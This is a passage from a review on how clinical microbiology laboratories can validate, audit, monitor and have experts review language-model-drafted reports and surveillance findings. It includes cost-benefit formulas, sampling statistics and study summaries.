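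Vendors can update a model without notice, so a laboratory that validated the old version might be releasing reports from one it has never tested. It can avoid this by running the model on its own computers or by signing a contract that fixes the version.

Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad describe a machine-learning system that decides which biochemistry reports can go out without manual review. It passed 88.14% of reports with a false-negative rate of 0.62%, and the median reporting time fell from 89 to 68 minutes. They want such studies to report wrong releases and unnecessary holds separately, because a wrong release can mislead a doctor, while an unnecessary hold only delays the report. The system checked whether reports were fit to release but did not write them, so it is more a precedent for automating release decisions than for automating interpretation.

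### When review is worth its cost

Individual review is worthwhile when the harm it is expected to prevent exceeds the cost of review and delay:

*e* × *c* × *H* > (1 − *e*) × *f* × *h* + *R* + *D*.

As before, *e* is the model's error rate, *c* is the share of errors that the reviewer corrects, and *f* is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer makes wrong. *H* is the harm from a model error that gets through, *h* is the harm from an error that the reviewer introduces, *R* is the reviewer's time, and *D* is the harm from delay. *H*, *h*, *R* and *D* need the same unit, and minutes of an expert's time work well. An *H* of 500 means that preventing one such error would be worth 500 minutes of a microbiologist's time.

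The table applies the rule to two outputs. Every input is an assumption, and a laboratory would need to replace them with its own.

| | Comment on a negative urine culture | Call of carbapenem resistance |
|---|---|---|
| Model error rate (*e*) | 0.2% | 5% |
| Errors the reviewer corrects (*c*) | 50% | 50% |
| Harm from a model error (*H*) | 500 minutes | 5,000 minutes |
| **Harm prevented per report** | **0.5 minutes** | **125 minutes** |
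| Harm from reviewer's errors (*f* = 0.1%; *h* = 100 and 20,000 minutes) | 0.1 minutes | 19 minutes |
| Reviewer's time (*R*) | 1 minute | 10 minutes |
| Harm from delay (*D*) | 0.5 minutes | 20 minutes |
| **Total cost per report** | **1.6 minutes** | **49 minutes** |

Reviewing the urine comment costs about three times as much as it saves, and would be worthwhile only if the model were wrong more than about 0.64% of the time. Reviewing the carbapenem call is worthwhile at any error rate above about 2%. The 5% error rate in the table may well be too low, since about six in ten resistance flags were false in the earlier example of a hospital where 2% of isolates were carbapenem-resistant.

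If no microbiologist is available until morning, and the wait does 500 minutes' worth of harm instead of 20, holding the carbapenem call for review becomes worse than releasing it. The laboratory would do better to phone the ward at once with a provisional warning and have an expert confirm it the next day.

The rule also can't help with resistant isolates that the model fails to flag. The same earlier example had 18 of these among roughly 9,500 isolates. If a laboratory uses the model's conclusion to decide which isolates go to an expert, none of the 18 will. It is safer to base the decision on the measurement. A laboratory could send an expert every isolate with reduced susceptibility to carbapenems by EUCAST's screening breakpoints, whatever the model concludes. The Geneva laboratory already uses those breakpoints to choose which isolates to test for carbapenemases.

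### Checking a random sample

Experts can check whether the error rate of released reports is low enough by auditing a random sample. If they find no errors in *n* reports, they can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. The rule works because, if the error rate were *p*, the chance of finding no errors would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is about 5% when *p* is 3/*n*. For a sample of 600 reports with no errors, the upper limit is about 0.5%.

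The break-even point for the urine comment was 0.64%, so a sample of 600 with no errors would be enough to support automatic release. One error would raise the upper limit on the error rate to about 0.8%, and the sample would no longer settle whether automatic release is justified. Three errors would raise the limit to about 1.3%.

A perfect score in a small study therefore doesn't show that a system is free of errors. Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad describe a system based on a Claude model that interpreted 100 reports from three Italian laboratories with no technical errors or hallucinations, but its true error rate could still be as high as 3%.

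Rare findings need a sample of their own. If 2% of isolates are carbapenem-resistant, a random sample of 600 will contain only about 12 resistant ones. Even if the model got all 12 right, it could still miss up to 22% of resistant isolates. To show that it misses fewer than 1%, the laboratory would need about 300 resistant isolates, and most laboratories would have to use stored ones.

The rule of three is also valid only if the auditors notice every error. If they notice only half, a sample of 600 in which they find no errors supports an upper limit on the error rate of about 1%, not 0.5%. Auditors should therefore interpret each case before they see the model's answer, as the technologists in Geneva did. This matters even more if the laboratory later uses the audit results to train or test a new version. Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad describe an AI system in clinical use that had influenced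 the human classifications used to retrain it, which affected the new version's apparent performance.

Audits can be slow. The Halifax laboratory receives about 180 urine cultures a day, of which about 77% are negative or show only normal bacteria. If it checked one in 20 of those, or about seven a day, it would take about three months to check 600. For every error it caught, it would miss about 19 others. It makes sense to check a much larger share in the first weeks and reduce that share as clean results accumulate.

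### Sending doubtful cases to an expert

Review by exception lies between full review and random sampling. An output might go to an expert if repeated runs of the model give different answers, if the answer conflicts with a rule-based expert system, or if the species has no breakpoint. Suppose these signals flag 10% of outputs, the expert reads only those, and they contain 70% of the errors. If the model is wrong 1% of the time overall, the error rate among the other 90% is about 0.33%.

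A laboratory would have to measure how many errors are caught by the signals it uses to flag outputs for review. Repeated runs won't reveal an error that the model makes every time. The model's stated confidence is also hard to rely on, because models differ widely in how readily they respond "I don't know."

Another option is to have a second language model judge the first one's output. In *LLM-as-a-judge for infection prevention and control and antimicrobial resistance impact*, Di Pumpo, Villani and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judges of 101 health messages written by language models. Human experts had already rated the messages from 1 to 5 on five aspects, including reliability and persuasiveness.

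The experts' median total score was 16 out of 25, and the models' medians were 18 or 19. After adjustment for differences between messages and aspects, the odds of a higher score were 3.9 to 5.7 times as high with a model as with the experts. The models were more lenient overall, but Claude and Gemini were stricter than the experts about the quality of information. Each model was fairly consistent when asked again (agreement of 0.68 to 0.84, where 1 is perfect). The experts also disagreed among themselves, so their ratings are an imperfect benchmark.

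A lenient judge can still be useful if it ranks bad outputs below good ones, because the laboratory can set a stricter pass mark. More worryingly, experts gave the lowest score in 11.7% of their ratings, while ChatGPT gave it in 1.4% and Claude and Gemini never did. A judge that rarely gives the lowest score may pass the outputs that most need expert review. Di Pumpo and colleagues recommend such judges only for screening under expert supervision. The study used public health messages, so a laboratory should test a judge on its own reports, for example by planting errors and counting how many the judge catches.

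### Monitoring after release

*Large language models require a new form of oversight* (Kellogg, Ye and colleagues, 2025) argues that hospitals should monitor a language model by capability, such as summarising or extracting data, instead of checking each task separately. In its hypothetical example, a hospital uses one model for three kinds of summary. Each kind occasionally leaves something out, but too rarely for anyone to see a pattern. When staff pool the errors, they find that the omissions happen when the input is too long, and they fix all three tasks at once.

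A microbiology laboratory could do the same for blood culture comments, summaries of old reports and surveillance entries written by one model. If it checked 200 outputs from each task and found no errors, the upper limit on the error rate would be 1.5% for each task and 0.5% for the three combined. The combined figure is an average, so one task could have a higher error rate than the others. Resistance calls would still need a separate audit.

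For routine monitoring, Kellogg and colleagues suggest that judge models and other automatic measures screen outputs often, and that people review the flagged cases and check the judge models from time to time. The highest-risk uses, such as treatment recommendations that no person reviews, would keep separate monitoring. The proposal is not backed by a trial, and Kellogg and colleagues acknowledge that hospitals still have to work out how often to check and how many errors to tolerate.

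An audit applies only to the model, rules and microbes it covered. When any of them changes, the laboratory should return the affected outputs to individual review until it has new evidence.

| Change | Outputs that return to individual review | Evidence for releasing them again |
|---|---|---|
| New model, version or prompt | All outputs from that model | Correct answers on stored cases, then a clean audit |
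| New breakpoints | Reports on the drugs and species affected | Correct answers on results close to the old and new cut-offs |
| New resistance mechanism in the area | Reports on species that might carry it | Correct answers on confirmed isolates with the mechanism |
| New analyser, culture medium or report format | Outputs that use its data | Agreement with experts on cases from the new set-up |
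| Too many errors in an audit | The task concerned, and others that may share the fault | A known cause, a fix and a new audit |

Some of these changes are predictable. EUCAST's breakpoint tables carry an expiry date, so a laboratory can schedule the check. A new resistance mechanism is harder to prepare for, because past audits contain no examples of it and the model may misclassify the first cases with full confidence. Microbiologists who notice an unusual pattern need a simple way to stop automatic release for that species, like the blank field the technologists in Taiwan used.

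Unannounced model updates need a different safeguard. The laboratory can run a fixed set of cases with known answers through the model every day. If the answers change by more than the usual variation between runs, it can suspend automatic release before looking for the cause. A set of 100 cases would probably reveal a large change, but it could easily miss a new error that affects one report in 500, so the random audit has to continue.

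## How should a patient's laboratory report be reviewed?

A reviewer should work out what the laboratory's own data show before reading the model's draft, and then check each claim in the draft separately. Most of this is ordinary laboratory practice, but a language model makes it harder by mixing measurements, inferences and advice in the same confident prose, which the reviewer has to separate. Nobody seems to have tested the whole procedure described here. Sprockel Díaz and colleagues, for example, did not study how an expert would catch their models' hallucinations and omissions.

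### What the reviewer needs to see

| On the screen | What it helps the reviewer catch |
|---|---|
| Specimen type, collection time, ward and clinical details | Advice for the wrong site of infection |
| Species, and how the laboratory identified it | Rules for a different species |
| MICs or zone sizes, with plate photographs | A misread zone, or a result close to a breakpoint |
| Resistance genes, with variant and sequence quality | A partial or misidentified gene |
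| Versions of the breakpoint table, resistance database and software | An outdated cut-off |
| Model version and prompt | An untested update, or a prompt that hints at the answer |
| Passages the model retrieved | A real source applied to the wrong drug or microbe |

The reviewer should see the specimen, species, measurements and genes next to the draft. Other material, such as the prompt, can be a click away, since few reviewers will read it for every report. If the measurements are missing, the reviewer should not approve the draft, however plausible it sounds.

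### Evidence first, draft second

The review starts with the specimen and the species because they can change what a measurement means. EUCAST's *Breakpoint tables for interpretation of MICs and zone diameters* (2026) classify an *E. coli* with an amoxicillin–clavulanate MIC of 16 mg/L as susceptible for oral treatment of an uncomplicated bladder infection, but resistant for intravenous treatment. A ceftriaxone MIC of 2 mg/L is "susceptible, increased exposure" (I) in most infections and resistant (R) in meningitis. When the interpretation does not fit the specimen or species, the report often contains advice that would be sound for a different patient, such as bladder-infection treatment on a blood culture report.

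Specimen quality also matters. For sputum with many squamous cells, the Australian Commission suggests a comment that the specimen is probably contaminated with bacteria from the mouth and throat. If a model receives only the culture result, its interpretation cannot take the squamous cells into account.

Next, the reviewer reads the measurements and gene results and notes a provisional conclusion before opening the draft, since a draft can sway even an attentive expert. The note should list anything the report must mention. The reviewer also questions surprising measurements at this stage. Children's Minnesota's laboratory procedure *Enterobacterales without concern for AmpC Susceptibility Reporting* (2024) requires staff to confirm any carbapenem resistance by another method before reporting it. If reviewers skip the independent reading, their "first" conclusions will match the drafts almost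 perfectly, including drafts with planted errors.

### Checking the draft

The reviewer then breaks the draft into separate claims, checking susceptibility claims against the measurements and the breakpoint table, and gene claims against a curated resistance database such as CARD or ResFinder. On its *Bacteria* page, EUCAST asks laboratories to consult its breakpoint tables, guidance documents, expected phenotypes and expert rules together before they release any report.

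The correct way to report a result can depend on the version of the EUCAST breakpoint table. EUCAST used to advise laboratories to report carbapenem results as tested, even for bacteria that produce a carbapenemase. Version 16.0 replaced this advice with a warning comment for isolates that test S or I (Holzknecht, 2026, *Background for new carbapenem breakpoints and comments*). EUCAST revised the comment in version 16.1, less than six months later.

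The model should use the version of the breakpoint table that the laboratory has adopted, which isn't always the newest. Otherwise, its comment may contradict the S, I and R categories printed above it. Laboratories need time to adopt a new version. At Mersey and West Lancashire Teaching Hospitals, an English hospital trust, clinical scientists review each one, and doctors and managers then agree on any changes (*EUCAST Antimicrobial Susceptibility Testing*, 2026).

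Omissions are harder to spot than false statements, because nothing on the page looks wrong. EUCAST's *Clinical Breakpoint Tables v. 16.0* (2026) includes a note that the lower dose of piperacillin–tazobactam is not adequate for isolates resistant to third-generation cephalosporins. A comment that such an isolate is "susceptible to piperacillin–tazobactam", without giving the dose, could therefore be true and still mislead the doctor. The reviewer's own list is the best protection. Without it, an omission may be noticed only when ward staff phone with a question or the treatment fails.

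A draft can also reveal something the laboratory meant to withhold. For example, the comment might say that ciprofloxacin would work when the laboratory has hidden the ciprofloxacin result. Software can catch this by comparing the drugs named in the comment with those in the released results.

The reviewer then sets the wording, which should make clear what the laboratory measured, what it infers and how certain that inference is. The right degree of certainty can depend on the patient. When a likely contaminant grows in only one set of blood culture bottles from a patient outside intensive care, the Australian Commission suggests writing that it "most likely represents contamination". For a coagulase-negative staphylococcus from an intensive care patient, its suggested comment allows for either infection or contamination. A doctor may treat a contaminant as a proven infection if the wording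 is too strong, and will have to phone to ask what the report means if it is too vague.

### Releasing, recording and correcting

The reviewer can now approve, amend or reject the draft. Amending makes sense when the fault is limited, such as a missing dose. If the main conclusion is unsupported, rejecting the draft and writing a new comment from the data is safer, because an edited version may keep the original slant. A reviewer who almost never rejects a draft may have an excellent model or may have stopped checking. Planting errors in some drafts can help show whether the reviewer is still checking.

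The laboratory should save the evidence the reviewer saw, as it stood at the time, together with:

- the model's draft and the text that went out
- the reviewer's name and first conclusion
- the decision and the reason for any change
- the times of the draft, the review and the release
- any phone call, with the name of the person who took it

Without these details, it may be impossible to tell later whether an error came from the measurement, the retrieved passage, the model or the reviewer. A laboratory can test its records by picking an old report at random and trying to reconstruct how it was made.

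Ang and colleagues propose a similar checklist of ten items for research papers. It covers the model and date of use, the purpose, the input, the prompts and what the researchers did with the output. It also covers checks on citations, code and databases, the expert review, and whether other people can see the records. A hospital also needs to record the times and phone calls, because it may have to establish what a doctor knew when choosing a treatment.

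If the reviewer works elsewhere, the record should include the location. Newitt (2026) reports that the College of American Pathologists, which accredits laboratories, wants the patient's report to identify the remote site by an address or a code. The Croatian *National recommendations of the Working Group for Post-analytics* say that the report need not mention that software released a result automatically, but that the laboratory system must record it.

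The laboratory should phone urgent measured results to the ward, such as a positive blood culture and its Gram stain, while the reviewer is still checking the model's interpretation. In a study cited by the Australian Commission, mortality was half as high when the laboratory stained and reported positive blood cultures within an hour. This comparison may exaggerate the benefit if patients with slower results differed in other ways. The Commission recommends that callers say who they are, then give the situation, the background, the assessment and the recommendation, in that order. The listener then reads the result back. A call counts as failed if its record shows when it took place but not who received the result.

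If an error turns up after a report is released, the laboratory should phone the treating doctor, then issue a clearly marked correction that explains what changed. It should keep the original on file because someone may have acted on it. The laboratory should also search for other reports in which the same model version could have made the same mistake. The correction is incomplete if the old conclusion remains in another document, such as a discharge letter.

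### A worked example: what one gene can show

The invented draft report on *bla*CTX-M by Ang and colleagues fits four claims into one sentence, and each needs its own evidence.

| Step in the draft | Why it is unsupported | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The isolate carries *bla*CTX-M | A poor sequence or partial gene can give a false match | Variant, sequence quality, software and database versions |
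| It is therefore resistant | A gene does not always produce resistance | Species and susceptibility results |
| It resists all beta-lactams | ESBLs generally leave carbapenems active | A result for each drug, and a search for other resistance genes |
| It is an outbreak threat | One isolate cannot show spread | Related isolates, with dates and places that connect the patients |

The evidence for resistance varies by drug. In *Molecular detection of blaCTX-M gene to predict phenotypic cephalosporin resistance*, a study of *E. coli* from blood in Vietnam, 86% of isolates with the gene were resistant to cefotaxime, 57% to ceftazidime and 50% to cefepime. All three are cephalosporins, so the draft would often be wrong even within that one group of beta-lactams. NordicAST (2026), the Nordic committee on susceptibility testing, also expects several combinations of a beta-lactam and an inhibitor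 to work against ESBLs. A doctor who believed the draft might avoid meropenem, which would probably work, and choose a more toxic drug.

But a reviewer who corrects this error shouldn't assume that a carbapenem will work. In *Clinical performance of the VITEK REVEAL fast antimicrobial susceptibility test*, 29 of 100 isolates carried a CTX-M gene, and five of the 29 also carried a carbapenemase gene. That share would be much lower in many hospitals, but the study shows why a reviewer who finds one resistance mechanism should still look for others.

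The absence of the gene can also mislead, and how often depends on the hospital. *The genotypic antibiogram* (Sunagawa, Tigh and colleagues, 2024) found that 97% of *E. coli* isolates without *bla*CTX-M at a Nebraska hospital were not resistant to ceftriaxone. In the Vietnamese study, only 66% of isolates without the gene were susceptible to cefotaxime, a closely related drug. About 70% of all the Vietnamese isolates were resistant to cefotaxime, so a test for this one gene had many more resistant isolates to miss. A model trained on the Nebraska data could therefore give dangerous advice in Vietnam.

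If the genetic and susceptibility test results conflict, the Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute recommends repeating both tests and checking whether the culture contains more than one strain. If the conflict remains, the laboratory should report both results, according to *Correlation between Identification of β-Lactamase Resistance Genes and Antimicrobial Susceptibility Profiles*. A susceptible result alone doesn't settle the choice of treatment. In a trial described in the same paper, piperacillin–tazobactam appeared active in the laboratory against ceftriaxone-resistant bacteria, but mortality with it was 8.6 percentage points higher than with meropenem.

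The revised statement by Ang and colleagues, which calls the gene "consistent with possible extended-spectrum beta-lactam resistance" and leaves the rest open, is accurate when only the genome is available. But it gives the doctor little to act on. Once the susceptibility results arrive, the reviewer could write something more useful:

"*E. coli* grew from blood. It tested resistant to ceftriaxone and susceptible to meropenem. A CTX-M gene is the likely cause of the ceftriaxone resistance. No carbapenemase gene was detected. This result alone does not show spread between patients."

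The laboratory can still tell the infection control team about the gene, since EUCAST recommends detecting ESBLs for infection control. Confirming an outbreak requires a separate investigation.

### Grading the two versions

Ang and colleagues grade AI outputs with MicrobeGuardGPT, which is a rubric, not software. An output is reliable if its claims are correct and verifiable, and partially reliable if it has minor gaps but remains usable. It is unsupported if key claims lack evidence, and unsafe if it could seriously mislead someone or prompt action without evidence. The rubric applies these four grades to eight aspects: factual accuracy, biological reasoning, hallucination, citations, reproducibility, code, workflow and safety.

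Ang and colleagues grade the original draft as unsafe because it implies decisions about treatment and outbreak control without evidence. They grade the revised statement as partially reliable or reliable, depending on whether the laboratory has documented the gene variant, software, database and other evidence. Basing the grade on documentation seems right, since a reviewer cannot verify a claim that has no record behind it.

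Ang and colleagues acknowledge that the rubric has not been validated. It has no tested rule for combining the eight grades, and nobody has shown that two reviewers would usually agree. A laboratory could still use it to prompt discussion, and decide whether to release a draft based on its worst grade, but should not treat "reliable" as proof that a report is safe.

### When to ask a second specialist

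A reviewer should ask for help when a claim lies outside their expertise or the evidence does not settle it. EUCAST's *When there are no breakpoints* (2026) describes treatment advice without breakpoints as "a specialist task" with no fixed procedure, so a microbiologist may want to consult an infectious disease physician. A bioinformatician can help if the claim depends on how software assembled a genome. A second opinion is also sensible before changing a result from R to S, because a mistake in that direction is more dangerous than the reverse.

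Ang and colleagues recommend that studies testing models use at least two expert reviewers where possible, with disagreements settled by consensus or through an adjudicator. A laboratory could adapt this for difficult reports by having a second specialist read the data before hearing the first one's opinion. The laboratory would repeat any measurement they disagreed about. If they disagreed about what a measurement meant, someone named in advance, such as the laboratory director, would decide. In the meantime, the doctor would receive the measured results and cautious provisional advice. The laboratory would keep both opinions on record.

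Some disagreements are about reporting policy. Mancini (2025), in *Information and Recommendations*, reports that Swiss laboratories vary significantly in how they report cephalosporins for bacteria that produce ESBLs. The Swiss committee on susceptibility testing recommends following the EUCAST breakpoint tables, under which laboratories report these results as tested, whether or not the isolate has an ESBL. A laboratory should settle such a question once and put the answer in the model's instructions, so that reviewers do not have to argue about it for every isolate.

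### Testing a model before use

A laboratory should test a model on its own cases even if another hospital has already done so. According to *Working out AI validation and implementation* (Albert, 2025), the College of American Pathologists advises full local validation of purchased AI tools, including those with US regulatory approval. *Artificial intelligence in laboratory medicine*, a policy report from the US professional association ADLM, recommends first defining what the system is for. The laboratory can then verify that the system meets its specifications and validate that it works well enough for that purpose.

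Albert describes how a Texas hospital tested software that looks for prostate cancer. The pathologist in charge chose 318 slides, including small cancers, unusual forms and harmless tissue that resembles cancer, and rechecked each original diagnosis. The software gave none of the 104 cancerous slides a low probability of cancer. This was a good result on a difficult set of cases, but by the rule of three the software could still miss up to about 3% of cancers.

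A microbiology laboratory needs difficult cases of its own.

| Test case | What the model should do |
|---|---|
| ESBL together with AmpC or a carbapenemase | Mention both, or ask for a confirmatory test |
| Carbapenemase producer that tests susceptible to meropenem | Identify the risk and add EUCAST's warning |
| Resistance gene in an isolate that tests susceptible | Report the conflict and suggest repeating both tests |
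| Species with no breakpoint | Refer the case to a specialist instead of inventing a category |
| Missing or contradictory specimen details | Ask for the details before interpreting the result |

Few laboratories see enough mixed-mechanism isolates in a year to test a model, so most may have to use stored or reference strains or share isolates with other laboratories. If a model interprets 30 of these isolates correctly, its true error rate on such isolates could still be as high as about 10%. That result would support using the model to draft reports for expert review, but not to release them automatically. The laboratory should report results for rare cases separately, because a high score on common cases can hide errors on rare ones.

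It also helps to set the maximum acceptable error rate before seeing any results. The laboratory can then run each case several times to check whether the answers vary, and try the model on incoming reports without showing its drafts to doctors. Under the Croatian recommendations for automatic release systems, laboratories should compare automatic with manual decisions, investigate every discrepancy and have the laboratory manager approve the outcome. The same approach would suit a language model. Yu, in *Are Large Language Models ready for the lab medicine?*, advises starting with low-risk uses.

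Testing continues once the model is in use. According to Albert, the University of Pittsburgh runs daily controls on one AI tool that measures stained tissue, and checks this and other models monthly. It also aims to review how some of them perform in practice at least every six months. Pittsburgh developed these procedures itself because there were no formal guidelines, so the intervals are a reasonable starting point, not an established standard.

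### Protecting patient data

A laboratory should send a model only the information needed for the task, and only through a system that the hospital has approved for patient data. Names and record numbers are rarely necessary, but the specimen type, kidney function and previous treatment may be. Removing every clinical detail to protect privacy can therefore make the answer worse. Running the model on the hospital's own computers avoids sending these details to an outside company, but the hospital still has to control who can see them.

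Sprockel Díaz and colleagues removed all direct identifiers from the data before giving it to the models. They also turned off the chatbots' memory, deleted each conversation and chose settings that kept the data out of future training. However, one researcher kept the identifiable records on a password-protected personal computer instead of a secure hospital server. Stored files like these can expose patients even when a hospital is careful about what it sends to the model.

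Removing names does not always make a patient anonymous. Ang and colleagues warn that microbial data may include locations, outbreak links and health details, all of which need access controls. A rare infection, a date and a small town may be enough to identify someone. The audit record contains the same details, so it needs the same protection as the patient's other laboratory records. The laboratory should also find out whether the vendor keeps copies of prompts and outputs, for how long, and who can read them.

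## How should surveillance and outbreak findings be reviewed?

When a model flags a possible outbreak, staff should straight away take precautions that are easy to take and reverse, while a microbiologist and an epidemiologist find out whether the outbreak is real. Both should agree before anyone closes a ward or warns the public. This review is harder than checking one patient's report, because the evidence is spread across laboratories, wards and sometimes countries, and a language model usually receives only part of it. Models can already reduce how much people have to read, but there is much less evidence that they can tell a real outbreak from a false one, and some proposed systems have no published accuracy figures.

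### Counting infections in a hospital

Hospitals count certain infections to see whether their prevention measures work. One of these is the central line-associated bloodstream infection (CLABSI), which starts from a catheter in a large vein. In the US, hospital staff called infection preventionists identify CLABSIs using a definition from the National Healthcare Safety Network (NHSN), the national surveillance system. They must judge whether the bacteria came from the catheter or from elsewhere in the body, and whether a skin microbe is a contaminant.

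Rodriguez-Nava, Egoryan and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a large language model for identifying central line-associated bloodstream infections*, tested a secure version of GPT-4 at Stanford. They chose 40 patients, of whom the hospital's infection prevention team had classified 20 as having a central line-associated bloodstream infection (CLABSI) and 20 as not having one. For each patient, the model received two progress notes and the blood culture results that had triggered the review. It correctly identified 16 of the 20 infections (80% sensitivity) but only 7 of the 20 non-cases (35% specificity).

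In 11 of the 17 disagreements, the deciding fact was in the patient's chart but not in the material the model received. Four patients, for example, already had the infection when they were admitted. When the researchers added the missing facts to the prompt by hand, the model corrected its answer in 10 of the 11 cases, which raised sensitivity to 90% and specificity to 75%. Retrieval played no part in this improvement, although Gorenshtein and colleagues credit it. The researchers could not upload the NHSN guidelines because the model's input limit was too small.

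The higher figures are a best case because the researchers already knew which answers were wrong and which facts would matter. They also added facts only where the model had disagreed with the experts, so none of its 23 correct answers could become wrong. In an earlier conference abstract, *Utility of a Large Language Model for Identifying Central Line-Associated Bloodstream Infections* (2025), the same team expected a specificity of 80% with complete information, slightly higher than the model achieved.

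Some of the model's errors were clinically reasonable but broke the surveillance definition. For example, it treated a temperature of 37.8°C with a fast heartbeat as a fever and so counted a skin bacterium as a real infection, which the NHSN definition did not allow. Reviewers therefore have to check each case against the definition, even when the model's reasoning makes clinical sense. Hospitals' infection rates are comparable only if they all apply the definition the same way.

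The infection preventionists estimated that they spent an average of 75 minutes on each case, while the model took 5 minutes, including data entry. Rodriguez-Nava and colleagues suggest using the model as a first screen, with people reviewing only the cases it flags. Suppose a hospital has 100 patients to review, 10 of whom have a CLABSI.

| | Limited records | Missing facts added |
|---|---|---|
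| Non-cases the model clears | 32 of 90 | 68 of 90 |
| Infections the model misses | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Cases left for people to review | 66 | 31 |
| Staff time saved | about 34 hours | about 78 hours |

The second column overstates how well the model does, because it leaves out the time someone would need to find the missing facts. In both columns, the missed infections also make the hospital look safer than it is. Staff would not notice these infections if they reviewed only the flagged cases, so a hospital that uses this screen needs to audit a sample of the cases the model clears.

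Models do better when the answer is already in the text. Laboratories often type results for last-line antibiotics into a comment box, where surveillance software can't easily use them. Chou, Hauser and colleagues trained several models to read these comments, using 7,527 entries from 115 US Veterans Affairs medical centres (*Extracting antibiotic susceptibility from free-text microbiology reports using natural language processing*, 2025). The language models were versions of BERT, an older and smaller type that sorts text into categories instead of writing answers.

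The best language model had an F1 score of 0.986 for ceftazidime–avibactam and 0.984 for ceftolozane–tazobactam, where 1 is perfect. The ceftolozane–tazobactam score fell to 0.889 without the rules that experts had written to tidy the text first. For carbapenemase tests, XGBoost, a conventional machine-learning method, scored 0.954, compared with 0.924 for the best language model. Misspellings, antibiotics with similar names and unusual wording caused many of the errors.

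Chou and colleagues tested the models on stored reports, not in live surveillance. They also split the entries at random, so most hospitals probably contributed to both the training and the test data. The models could do worse on reports from a hospital that uses its own abbreviations. If a model misread one of those abbreviations every time, the error could look like a sudden rise in resistance at that hospital. A reviewer can quickly check for this error by reading a few of the original comments, so the surveillance database should link every entry to its source text.

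### Looking for outbreaks in the news

News reports sometimes reveal an outbreak before official figures do. Many health agencies look for such reports with Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS), a system led by the World Health Organization (WHO). By the end of 2025, 120 countries and 30 organisations and networks were using it, according to WHO's *Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources*. The system processes hundreds of thousands of articles a day, sorts them by topic and picks out details such as places.

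Version 2.0 launched on 13 October 2025. The launch announcement, reposted by EMPHNET as *WHO upgrades its public health intelligence system to boost global health security*, lists AI among the improvements. But WHO's *Collaboration*, which predates the launch, describes a first release centred on a new multilingual interface, with advanced AI analysis to follow. Functions planned or in development include summaries of groups of articles, alerts about unusual events and a score for an article's relevance to a particular user. At that time, the system identified topics mainly with keyword rules.

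People still decide what the articles mean. In Ghana, more than 50 users from health, veterinary, environmental and disaster agencies monitor, verify and share signals, according to an EIOS newsletter (2025). WHO's Africa office has added an AI classifier that highlights articles likely to contain a real alert, but analysts assess them. An earlier EIOS newsletter (2025) describes the classifier but gives no figures for false alarms or missed outbreaks.

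The same newsletter reports that South Korea's disease control agency screened nearly 100,000 articles from June to October 2023 and found 425 events. That is about 650 articles and three events a day, few enough events for people to verify individually. The screening found eight of them an average of 20 days before official postings. Such early warning is valuable, but it came in fewer than 2% of the events, and the figures don't show how many outbreaks the screening missed.

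ICT&health's *How data and AI help detect and fight Ebola outbreaks* (2026) cites Etien Luc Koua of WHO's Africa office as saying that epidemic intelligence has cut the time to detect an outbreak from seven days to two. The reduction reflects the whole effort, including people and reporting networks, so it does not measure what AI added.

### What developers have measured, and what they have only demonstrated

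The most detailed test of language models on outbreak reports comes from the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science service. The first comparison, *Epidemic Information Extraction for Event-Based Surveillance using Large Language Models* (Consoli, Markov and colleagues, 2024), found that most of the models beat EpiTator, an older program for the same job, but two did worse. *An Epidemiological Knowledge Graph extracted from the World Health Organization's Disease Outbreak News* (Consoli, Coletti and colleagues, 2025) describes a later system that combines three open models by majority vote. If two models extract 15 cases from a report and the third extracts 17, the system records 15.

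The researchers compared the system's answers with expert annotations of 171 reports. Precision is the share of the system's answers that were correct, and recall is the share of the correct answers it found.

| Information | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 98.8% | 93.1% |
| Date | 92.8% | 81.3% |
| Disease | 79.4% | 98.8% |
| Number of confirmed cases | 78.8% | 59.1% |

The system was very good at finding the country but poor at finding the number of cases, and the number of cases matters most for judging how serious an outbreak is. About one in five of the case counts it gave was wrong, and it missed about four in ten of those it should have found. The researchers could not test its death counts because the experts had not annotated deaths. They expect similar accuracy for deaths but have no data to support that.

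The researchers also checked their dataset against official statistics by plotting its yearly cases of MERS, a coronavirus disease, in Saudi Arabia against WHO's confirmed totals. A perfect match would give a slope of 1, but the 95% confidence interval for the slope was 0.10 to 0.62, or 0.30 to 0.69 without 2013, the year the researchers regard as the start of the epidemic. They suggest that the 2013 reports mixed possible and confirmed cases. The dataset may be good enough to show when an epidemic rose and fell, but not how many people were ill.

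Reviewers should also check how such a dataset groups diseases. The ten most common disease names in this one include both "Avian influenza", with 570 events, and "H5N1", a type of avian influenza, with 51. An analyst who searched for only one name would miss events filed under the other. The published prompt also instructs the models to file the number of deaths under "cases". This may be just a typing error in the paper, but an epidemiologist could not spot this kind of mistake without seeing the prompt.

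The three models are now old, and newer ones would probably do better, but the Joint Research Centre remains cautious. Its July 2026 report, *The Digital Health Perspectives*, presents several working prototypes and concludes that responsibility should stay with people. Its *AI can improve disease surveillance in Europe, but human oversight remains essential* (2026) calls the research exploratory.

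More ambitious systems have less evidence to support them. *ARIES* (Wattamwar and Akwafuo, 2026) describes a team of AI agents that answers questions about outbreaks. A manager agent divides each question among three others, which search research papers, US health statistics and WHO's outbreak reports. The manager then looks for contradictions, such as a low official risk rating alongside a rise in deaths, and writes a briefing.

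The researchers put one question about mpox to four versions of the system and compared the length of the reports and the number of sources. The shortest report had 323 words and 3 sources, and the longest had 2,962 words and 20 sources. This was a demonstration, because they did not check whether the answers were correct. They conclude that the system's speed and cross-checking exceed "manual capabilities", but no epidemiologist attempted the question.

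The versions' reports also conflicted, with one stating that the two types of mpox in the question had similar clinical characteristics and another describing the group that includes the first type as more virulent. A health agency that ran only one version would have missed this important disagreement. The version that used GPT-4o for every agent ended with placeholders instead of links to its sources, so a reviewer could not have checked it.

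*AI Agents and Epidemic Intelligence on Respiratory Infectious Diseases* (Yang, Shan and colleagues, March 2026) proposes agents that would detect a threat, assess the risk, draft warnings and recommend a response. It illustrates the proposal with an invented outbreak, in which one agent connects social media posts about severe coughs and dying poultry with an unidentified virus in wastewater. Other agents predict the spread, draft alerts and suggest closing live poultry markets. A person must verify the alerts before they are sent.

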